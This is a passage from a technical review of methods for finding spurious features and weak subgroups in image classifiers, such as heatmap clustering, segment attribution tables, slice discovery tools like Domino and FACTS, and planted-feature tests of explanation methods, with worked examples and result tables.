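Skull-stripping removes everything except the brain from a scan, and it usually makes classifiers for Alzheimer's disease more accurate. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They took 990 MRI scans of 159 patients and 990 of 201 healthy people from ADNI, a large research database, and matched the two groups by age and sex. They kept all of a person's scans in the same data split, so a network could not score well by recognising individuals.

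The researchers trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. Within each set of four, one version kept the original grey levels and the other three were purely black and white, each with a different brightness threshold. Making a scan black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter, which Alzheimer's disease affects, but keeps much of the brain's shape. The table gives the average AUC, first on unseen ADNI scans and then on 759 scans from the researchers' own studies in Austria.

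| Scan version | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, stripped | Austria, with skull | Austria, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On ADNI, skull stripping raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82, and also removing the tissue contrast lowered it by at most 0.04. The heatmaps for stripped scans were brightest at the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and outline, which stripping turns into a sharp edge against a black background. In further support of this, the heatmaps for stripped grey-level scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for stripped black-and-white scans, but at most 0.23 with those for scans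 that included the skull. Part of this similarity is probably because LRP gives little or no relevance to the black area around a stripped brain.

Brain shrinkage is an established sign of Alzheimer's disease, so the outline is not a purely spurious feature. But in a stripped scan, the outline also depends on how the software draws the boundary. In the Austrian scans, stripping shifted the measured brain volume relative to ADNI, by different amounts for patients and healthy people. The advantage of stripping shrank from 0.11 to 0.01. The volume shift can't be the whole explanation, because two of the black-and-white models trained on scans with the skull also fell almost to chance, although the brain volumes in those scans had not shifted in this way.

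In this case, retraining the networks on altered scans gave stronger evidence that they use the outline than SpRAy did. The heatmaps formed groups that matched the diagnosis for only one of the three models that Tinauer and colleagues discuss in detail, the one that used scans with the skull and the high threshold. In one of those groups, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the skull, an implausible place to look for Alzheimer's disease.

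### When position determines the groups

SpRAy compares heatmaps location by location, so it can split one strategy into several groups if the feature moves. Suppose we add two more pictures to the four-heatmap example, with the tag in the opposite corner. Their heatmaps have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.1 with the rest. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, followed by 1.67 three times, so SpRAy finds three groups although the classifier uses only two kinds of evidence. This happens in PASCAL VOC with the tags on portrait and landscape pictures.

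Brain scans allow a partial test of this effect, because researchers can warp each brain to a standard shape. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used iron-sensitive scans. For the network trained on stripped scans, SpRAy found separate groups of heatmaps in the patients' original coordinates, but the groups merged after alignment. Alignment can also hide a real strategy if the network uses position. Networks with similar accuracy can also use different strategies. Another network, trained to focus on the brain without stripping, was about as accurate (75.9% compared with 77.0%), but its aligned heatmaps formed groups that largely matched the diagnosis.

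Ordinary photographs have no standard shape to align to. Anders and colleagues tried clustering attributions in the network's intermediate layers, where the features depend less on exact pixels. For "swimming trunks", the groups separated best at one of these layers. The two most distinct groups showed good examples of trunks, and the third showed bare male torsos. SpRAy has difficulty with objects whose position varies between images, and Delzer and Bender found that it also struggles with complex features and very small subgroups.

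### Segment attribution tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise heatmaps by the names of image regions instead of their positions. A segmentation model first outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For segment $i$, which covers the set of pixels $M_i$, the average attribution is

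$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p,$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of this average and rank the segments within each image, with 1 as the highest. They then combine the tables from many images by segment name.

In the made-up duck heatmap from earlier, the duck's four cells add up to 14, and so do the lake's four cells, so both segments average 3.5. The other eight cells add up to 2 and average 0.25. The duck and the lake would tie for first place. Averaging stops a large segment from ranking first just because of its size, but it can understate the importance of a large background if only a small part of it matters. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a segment counted for or against the class.

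There are two ways to combine the tables. Relative aggregation averages a segment's attribution over only the images that contain it. Absolute aggregation includes every image and counts a missing segment as zero. The difference matters for a rare feature, as this invented example for 100 horse pictures shows:

| Segment | Pictures containing it | Relative aggregate | Absolute aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
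| Watermark | 20 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Mane | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The watermark ranks first in the relative table and second in the absolute one, so an engineer looking for rare spurious features should start with the relative table and check how many images each row is based on.

Hinns and Martens tested the tables on Biased Action Recognition, a set of photographs of six actions, each shown in a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing, only in the training photographs. They trained one network on these. To make a second network less biased, they added some of the test photographs and used random cropping and flipping. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more attribution to the person than the first did, and generally less to rock, water and sea. But the person came first in only one of the six tables (three classes for each of two networks), so even the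 less biased network relied heavily on the setting.

The second experiment used horses and zebras from ImageNet. Hinns and Martens placed a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures, trained networks with different shares of marked zebras, and tested each network with and without watermarks on the zebras. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once at least 15% of the training zebras had it. Accuracy was fairly stable at 25%. Above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved from about 2.3 to 1.5, and the gap in accuracy between marked and clean test pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 points. At 50 points, the network used only the watermark and labelled every clean zebra "horse".

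The tables therefore revealed the watermark before accuracy did, and they kept it in a single row wherever it appeared. But Hinns and Martens had themselves put "watermark" on the list of twelve segments. A feature that nobody lists won't get a row unless the segmentation model finds and names it on its own. SpRAy needs no such list, so an engineer could use it to find candidate features and then measure them with a table.

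### Using the tables to find a gap in the data

The same tables could help to explain a subgroup shift, although no study appears to have tested this. A segment's absolute aggregate is its relative aggregate multiplied by the share of images that contain the segment. If the absolute aggregate changes between training and deployment while the relative aggregate stays the same, the share of images that contain the segment has probably changed.

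In Waterbirds, the share of landbirds on water rises from 5% in the training set to 50% in the test set. If "water" has a relative aggregate of 0.004 among landbirds in both sets, its absolute aggregate rises from 0.0002 to 0.0020. A rise in the relative aggregate would instead suggest that the images themselves had changed or that the classifier responds to them differently.

Comparing classes in the training set can show what the set is missing. In Waterbirds, the tables would show that water is common behind waterbirds and rare behind landbirds. If "water" also has a high relative aggregate, the engineer has a specific reason to collect more images of landbirds on water. With subgroup labels, the engineer could make a table for each subgroup and check whether the water ranks above the bird in the subgroup with the most errors.

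Errors by the segmentation model can look like a shift, so someone should check its outlines on a sample from each dataset before trusting the difference.

### Grouping images by what the classifier looks at

AttributionScanner avoids both the dependence on position and the need for segment names. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, use a Grad-CAM heatmap to weight the network's own features. Let $F_{ij}$ be the list of feature values in cell $(i, j)$ of the network's last grid, and let $W_{ij}$ be that cell's share of the attribution. Each image gets the description

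$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,F_{ij}.$$

Suppose the features of a water cell are (1, 0) and those of a bird cell are (0, 1). If 80% of the attribution falls on water and 20% on the bird, the description is (0.8, 0.2), wherever the water is in the picture. The system reduces these descriptions to two dimensions and clusters them into slices, with enough clusters to keep rare patterns separate. For each slice, it generates a synthetic picture that shows what the highlighted features have in common.

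A user then marks at least one slice as "core" or "spurious", and the system uses each remaining slice's distance to the marked ones to estimate how likely it is to be spurious. This works only if slices where the classifier relies on core features lie far from those where it relies on spurious ones. Xuan and colleagues note that this assumption can fail with many classes, since huskies and penguins may be far apart even when the classifier recognises both correctly.

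Ten machine-learning experts tried the system. One classifier detected grey hair in CelebA with 98.0% accuracy. It had perfect accuracy on some slices, but their heatmaps highlighted the mouth and eyes, perhaps because these show a person's age. A search for low-accuracy slices would have missed these. In another slice, with 72.4% accuracy, the heatmaps highlighted the background. Two other slices contained wrongly labelled images.

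On Waterbirds, the experts found some slices in which the classifier used the water or land background and others in which it used the bird. The birds looked very similar in one of the slices that relied on the bird, while in a slice that relied on land, the backgrounds were similar and the birds varied. The classifier seems to have used whichever was more consistent, the bird or the background. The experts already knew that it probably relied on backgrounds, so the test was not blind. Eight of the ten strongly agreed that the system helps to validate models, but two were neutral or disagreed somewhat when asked whether the synthetic pictures alone were enough to understand a slice.

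Xuan and colleagues then retrained the classifiers after adding noise to the regions highlighted in spurious slices. Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 85.7% to 89.6% when they used only the slices the experts had marked, and to 90.4% when they also used the system's estimates. They did not report worst-group accuracy, so the effect on minority subgroups is unclear.

### Concepts with a large weight that rarely occur with the class

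Heatmap summaries can reveal only features present in the images they cover. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) propose a search that starts from the network's weights. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder described earlier, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's calculations. As in the autoencoder, many of its units respond to a recognisable concept. The transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so they show how strongly one concept can affect another in general. Chen and colleagues call the resulting set of links between concepts a concept circuit.

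To examine a class, Chen and colleagues first find the concept that most increases the class's score. They then compare every other concept's weight on this target concept with how often the two are active together in images of the class. They treat a concept with a large weight as a legitimate cause of the prediction if it often occurs with the class, and as a possible spurious feature if it rarely does. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which earlier research had also identified.

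That last rule would fail on Waterbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so the method would treat water as a legitimate feature if it counted occurrences in those images. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining images from three collections, but most photographs of ducks in any collection probably show water. The method is therefore better at finding occasional features, such as graffiti, than at finding a typical background.

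Chen and colleagues point out that a large weight may also be misleading, because two unrelated concepts can have one between them by accident, even if they are rarely active together. Spurious features also have large weights and rare co-occurrence, so these two measures cannot distinguish them from accidents. To correct for such accidents, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two concepts occur together. They tested the corrected weights by disabling the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. The transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, compared with 66% after disabling random concepts and 60% after choosing concepts by their uncorrected weights. But the correction favours common concepts, so the test provides little evidence about the rare ones that the method flags as spurious. An engineer should confirm each of those separately, for example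 by adding graffiti to pictures of other trains.

Chen and colleagues also used circuits for individual images to repair a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. They compared the circuits for water and land backgrounds and disabled the concepts that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. Disabling the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. The repair requires training images with known backgrounds. They did not report results for either type of bird on water, although landbirds on water are the other minority subgroup.

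## Finding subgroups where the classifier fails

An engineer with a list of a classifier's errors can search it for a slice, a set of images that share a describable property and that the classifier gets wrong unusually often. Researchers call this search slice discovery. It usually requires labelled validation images, because a network that has memorised its training set makes few errors on that set.

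### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for slices in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to turn each validation image into an embedding.
2. Cluster the images by embedding, true label and the classifier's prediction, all at once.
3. Average the embeddings in each cluster, subtract the average for the cluster's most common class, and pick the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of landbirds might just be "bird".

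For the second step, let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its label, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $S_j$ cluster $j$. The clustering maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

$P(S_j)$ is the cluster's share of the images, and $P(z_i \mid S_j)$ is a normal distribution around the cluster's centre. The last two factors are the shares of that label and that prediction within the cluster, and $\gamma$ sets their weight. Eyuboglu and colleagues use $\gamma = 10$, fit 25 clusters, and keep those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

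### A cluster of errors with nothing in common

A high $\gamma$ can produce a cluster that is full of errors but whose images have no property in common. Suppose a set of landbird images forms two clusters of equal size, one with forest backgrounds and one with lakes. The embedding is a single number, centered at 0 for forests and 4 for lakes, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier mislabels 2% of the forest images and 90% of the lake images as waterbirds.

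A blurred photograph shows a sparrow in a forest, and the classifier labels it "waterbird". The table shows how well the photograph fits each of the two clusters, leaving out factors that are the same for both.

| $\gamma$ | Forest cluster | Lake cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | $e^{-8} \times 0.9$ = 0.0003 |
| 10 | $0.02^{10} = 10^{-17}$ | $e^{-8} \times 0.9^{10}$ = 0.0001 |

The sparrow stays with the forest birds when $\gamma = 1$ but joins the lake birds when $\gamma = 10$, even though its picture has no water. Suppose five more forest images join the cluster for unrelated reasons, such as a branch across the bird or a wrong label, and the cluster has only four landbirds on lakes. All ten images are errors, but their average embedding is 1.6, which is neither forest nor lake. A phrase chosen to match that average would describe none of them well.

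Real embeddings have many more dimensions than this example, even after Eyuboglu and colleagues compress them to 128, so differences between images add up and carry more weight. They recommend lowering $\gamma$ if the clusters look incoherent and raising it if they contain too few errors.

### When a confusion matrix is enough

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a classifier did much worse on a known slice of the data. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it suggested to describe the slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. In some of the cases counted as misses, Domino may have found a different slice where the classifier does badly but which nobody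 has labelled.

When a spurious correlation caused the errors in photographs, a confusion matrix, which sorts images by true class and predicted class, did better than Domino's clustering. The table applies the test accuracy of You and colleagues' Waterbirds network in each subgroup to two possible validation sets, which helps to show why this sorting works and when it doesn't.

| Type of error | Official validation set | Same proportions as in training |
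|---|---|---|
| Landbirds labelled "waterbird" | 96% are on water | 53% are on water |
| Waterbirds labelled "landbird" | 92% are on land | 38% are on land |

An engineer who looked through either group of errors on the official validation set would notice the background almost immediately. The pattern is much harder to see when the validation set has the training proportions, because most of the misclassified waterbirds are then on water. A user who hasn't identified the spurious feature will usually have validation data with the training proportions.

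### Strengthening the reliance first

Clustering methods have difficulty finding the subgroups where a network fails if the network has memorised the exceptions in its training data. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with NICO++ photographs, arranged so that about 95% of the images with a given context, such as grass, came from one class. The training accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training differed by only 0.1 points between images whose context matched their class and images whose context did not.

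They therefore train a second network with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which makes memorising harder. They choose the penalty strength that makes the predicted probability of the correct label vary most within each class. Images with the usual context then tend to get a high probability and the exceptions a low one. In this network, the gap in training accuracy was 23 points.

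FACTS then clusters each class separately, using CLIP embeddings and the second network's raw class scores. The usual measure is precision at 10, which is the fraction of the ten most typical images in a known slice's best-matching cluster that belong to that slice. FACTS and Domino tied on Waterbirds (1.0) and CelebA (0.9). On NICO++, which had five weak slices in each of six classes, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. Most of the gain came from the second network's class scores. Clustering on those alone scored 0.58, compared with 0.38 for CLIP embeddings alone.

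Ten good examples are enough to recognise a slice, but they are far from a full list of its images. On the same data, FACTS recovered only 34% of the images in an average slice, compared with 15% for Domino. FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute, which is false for UrbanCars. Because the clusters come from the second network, an engineer should check that the original classifier also fails on them.

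### Finding several weak subgroups in one class

Some earlier methods look for a single direction in the embedding space that separates a class's errors from its correct predictions. This doesn't work well if a class has two unrelated weak subgroups. For example, in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the broad class "aquatic mammals" contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. A ResNet-18 trained on the broad classes was 54.6% accurate on aquatic mammals, but only 34% on beavers and 37% on whales.

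Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, propose a method called DIM that finds several directions, one after another. Let $x$ be an image's CLIP embedding, and let $z$ be a list of numbers describing how the classifier handled the image, such as its loss, its class scores and whether it was right. After centring both, DIM looks for the unit vectors $w$ and $h$ that maximise

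$$E\left[(w^\top x)(h^\top z)\right],$$

so that images far along $w$ also share a pattern in the classifier's behaviour. DIM then subtracts what this direction explains and repeats the search. Finally, it assigns each image in a held-out set to the direction on which it scores highest and measures accuracy for each group.

On CIFAR-100, DIM detected 57.5% of the weak subgroups, compared with 35.0% for Domino and 45.0% for a method with one direction per class. But a version of DIM that ignored the classifier's behaviour still detected 52.5%, so using that behaviour added little to detection here. If two of the five subgroups in each of the 20 broad classes count as weak, these percentages correspond to 23, 14, 18 and 21 out of 40, and random guessing would find 16. The comparison assumes that the number of subgroups is known, which is rarely true in practice.

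### Masking images with heatmaps

CLIP embeds the whole picture, including details that the classifier ignores. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini et al., 2024) therefore computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image and gives CLIP only the regions above a threshold, so that clustering depends more on what the classifier used. Unlike heatmap clustering, this method compares the content of the highlighted regions rather than their positions.

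They first checked on CelebA whether the heatmaps highlight the spurious feature. A segmentation model outlined the hair (the core feature) and the face (a proxy for sex, the spurious feature), and they measured the intersection over union of each outline with the part of the heatmap above 0.7. In images affected by the spurious correlation, this overlap was significantly higher for the face than for the hair. This is only rough evidence, because hair can reveal sex too and they chose the threshold by looking at the maps.

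They then added the masking step to Domino, FACTS and Bias-to-Text. Bias-to-Text captions the images and searches for words that fit the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. The table gives precision at 10 without and with masking. The NICO++ columns differ in how often the context matches the class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
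|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% → 92% | 87% → 90% | 24% → 25% | 24% → 24% | 24% → 25.4% |
| Bias-to-Text | 92% → 97% | 64% → 70% | – | – | – |
| FACTS | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 55% → 60% | 60.8% → 66.7% | 61% → 65% |

Masking never lowered a score, but it raised scores by at most six points. It did little for Domino on NICO++, so irrelevant image content was probably not Domino's main problem there. Masking also can't help with a feature that isn't confined to one region of the image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. If a heatmap is misleading, masking may remove the evidence the engineer needs.

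### Searching in the classifier's own concepts

Domino and Bias-to-Text use an outside model to describe a slice. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that this description may fit the images without matching what the classifier used, and may also carry over the outside model's biases. For example, for a group of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text suggested "native" and Domino suggested "man".

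CB-SLICE, published in May 2026, instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which computes the class from its own predictions of named concepts. It has three steps:

1. For the misclassified validation images of each class, find the concepts that would change the predicted class most if someone switched them on or off.
2. Cluster the misclassified images by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring clusters that share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
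3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it, and record whether the model predicted them correctly.

The last step separates errors in predicting concepts from errors in predicting the class when the concepts are correct. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds and then classified them as waterbirds, which make up about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain these errors. In a CelebA cluster of blond men, the model predicted the concepts correctly but got the class wrong, because that combination of concepts was rare in men. Better recognition of size would address the first failure, and more images of the rare combination would address the second.

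The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on the same concept bottleneck models. Purity is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the known slice. The MNIST-Sum task is to add two handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Precision at 10, Domino | CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
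| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Part of the difference in purity may arise because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while Domino's clusters also contain correct predictions. The datasets also favoured CB-SLICE, because the list of concepts for Waterbirds included the background. CB-SLICE can't name a spurious feature missing from the list. An engineer with an ordinary network would first have to train a concept bottleneck model, whose failures might differ from the original network's.

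On an ordinary Waterbirds network, Domino scored 0.53 in this comparison, although it had scored 1.0 in the FACTS tests and 0.90 in the ViG-Bias tests. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set because a real user would not have a balanced sample. As with the confusion matrix, this choice probably explains much of the lower score.

### Tests on medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a version of Domino that clusters images without using class labels, so it can also sort unlabelled images from a hospital. They first inserted two artefacts into chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each appeared in 60%, 70% or 80% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, and in 40%, 30% or 20% of the others. In the test set, each appeared in half the images, whatever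 the diagnosis.

They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing accuracy on images with and without lines missed the much larger differences that the tag caused. The purer clusters had about the same accuracy as the true subgroups, although the method used no record of either artefact.

On real X-rays, the classifier was about 90% accurate in most clusters but less than 60% accurate in some. Grouping the X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal any subgroup with accuracy that low. On images of skin lesions, accuracy was only 5% in one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The skin clusters corresponded fairly well to the colour and size of the lesions, but splitting the images by those attributes did not reveal the same gaps in accuracy.

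These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of clustering. The method groups images partly by the classifier's prediction, while grouping by recorded attributes ignores it. Nearly all the skin lesions are benign, so any cluster made up mostly of lesions that the classifier called malignant will have low accuracy, even if the lesions have nothing else in common. In the cluster with 5% accuracy, the classifier must have called at least 680 of the 721 benign lesions malignant. The cluster may be just a collection of false alarms, and someone would have to look at the images to find out whether they share anything else.

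### Ranking images by a spurious feature

Two other methods find likely minority images without describing clusters in words. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorts the images in each class by how strongly they show a spurious feature. It uses a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because its neurons are easier to interpret. For each class, a person looks at the images that most activate the five most important neurons, along with heatmaps, and labels each neuron as core or spurious. The label can depend on the class. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

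Let $r_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, let $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ be its mean and standard deviation over class $c$, and let $S(c)$ be the neurons marked as spurious for that class. The image's spuriosity is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

Suppose a water neuron's activation on otter images has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it is the only spurious neuron, an image of an otter in a river with an activation of 3 scores +2, and an image of an otter on a rock with an activation of 1 scores −2. In the Waterbirds dataset, the lowest-ranked waterbirds were likewise on land.

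The ranking comes from a separate network, so it doesn't by itself show that a given classifier relies on the feature. To test this, Wang and colleagues compare the classifier's accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. They found 630 spurious neuron-class pairs across 357 ImageNet classes. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-ranked images overall, and the models tended to have large accuracy gaps in the same classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data affects these gaps far more than the training method does.

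In a few classes, models did better on low-ranked images. The feature was sometimes more strongly associated with another class, and many of the high-ranked images had wrong labels or showed several objects, so the ranking can also help find labelling errors.

### Blurring the training images

A test from August 2026 requires neither a person nor subgroup labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The idea is that a fully trained network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, but memorises the exceptions through fine details that blurring destroys. Kumar tried this with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

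| Subgroup | Training images flagged | Test accuracy, standard training | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The test flagged 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the flagged images were from a minority subgroup. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, versus 85.8% with the true subgroup labels.

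Waterbirds on land gained 23.5 points, while landbirds on water gained only 3.2. One reason may be that about half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, but a third of the flagged landbirds were on water. Rebalancing therefore raised the share of waterbirds on land in the training samples from 1.2% to about 13%, and the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to about 9%.

The flips could also occur without memorisation. Blurring hides a bird's bill but leaves a lake recognisable, so a classifier that uses both would depend more on the background and change its answer on minority images. If so, the test should work much less well for a spurious feature that blurring removes, such as a small watermark. Kumar reports one training run on one dataset and did not try other amounts of blur, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

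### Guarding against chance slices

A search through many clusters will often find one with low accuracy by chance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and an engineer sorts 500 validation images at random into 25 clusters of 20. Each cluster has a 4.3% chance of containing five or more errors, so there is a 67% chance that at least one cluster has an accuracy of 75% or less. Clustering partly by prediction makes this more likely.

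The best protection against mistaking a cluster of unrelated errors for a real subgroup is to find the clusters in one set of images and measure their accuracy in another, as the tests of Domino and DIM do. Images in the second set should be assigned to clusters by their embeddings alone. If the assignment also uses the classifier's predictions, a cluster of unrelated errors will gain more unrelated errors, and its accuracy will be low in the second set too.

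The engineer should also correct for the number of clusters tested. With the Bonferroni correction, each of 25 clusters needs a p-value of at most 0.05/25 = 0.002. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the number of errors required depends strongly on the size of the cluster:

| Images in cluster | Errors expected | Errors required | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 60% |
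| 100 | 10 | 20 | 80% |

Very small clusters can pass only if almost every image in them is an error, so it makes sense to set a minimum size beforehand. Spotlight, an earlier method that searches for regions of high loss, uses 2% of the validation data, which would be 24 images for Waterbirds. CB-SLICE has no fixed minimum but ranks small clusters lower by multiplying each cluster's score by $1 - e^{-N/\tau}$, where $N$ is the cluster's size and the user sets $\tau$. But a minimum size can hide a real problem. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, fewer than Spotlight's minimum.

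A large group with many errors may still lack a common cause. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether errors become more common as images fit a description more closely. If darkness causes the errors, for example, they should be most common in the darkest scenes. The method was developed for models that find and outline objects in images. A vision-language model scores how well each object or region fits a description, such as "bicycle at night", and one version of the test requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with a p-value below 0.05. An engineer who tests many descriptions still has to correct for multiple comparisons.

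## Checking whether an explanation has found the true cause

Heatmaps, concepts and slice descriptions can all lead an engineer to a suspected cause, such as the water behind a bird, and automatic methods can produce a great many of these. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) compares two heatmaps for each image, one from Grad-CAM and one from a second model that predicts whether the classifier is right. It flags images where the two differ strongly. On three datasets, this flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test images, though many repeated a few associations, such as tennis courts with the class "racquet". Dammu and Shah left it to future work to measure how many of these suspicions people would confirm.

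To find out how often explanations lead to the right cause, researchers can plant one and check whether the explanations reveal it.

### Planted features and the spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in a knee X-ray, or recognise ten dog breeds. They planted three features in the images, each paired with only one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They describe the blur as "non-visible" because it is easy to overlook. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50, with five random starts for each setting.

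To check that a model relied on the planted feature, they took images without it that the model had not assigned to the linked class $j$, and added the feature. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \text{ with feature}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

If the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a planted feature, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. So they knew what a correct explanation should show before looking at any.

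### What the heatmaps showed

They compared heatmaps with SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, in four ways:

| Measure | First heatmap | Compared with | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Faulty model, image with the feature | Ideal map showing only the feature | The method can locate a known feature |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Faulty model, ordinary image | Sound model, ordinary image | Nothing looks wrong on ordinary images |
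| False alarm (FAM) | Sound model, image with the feature | Faulty model, image with the feature | A sound model may look faulty |
| False alarm, ideal (FAM-GT) | Sound model, image with the feature | Ideal map showing only the feature | A sound model may look faulty |

They treat SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The next table gives their results for the tag, with those for the blur in the last two columns. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

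| Task and method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT | Blur, K-SSD | Blur, CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
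| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
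| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

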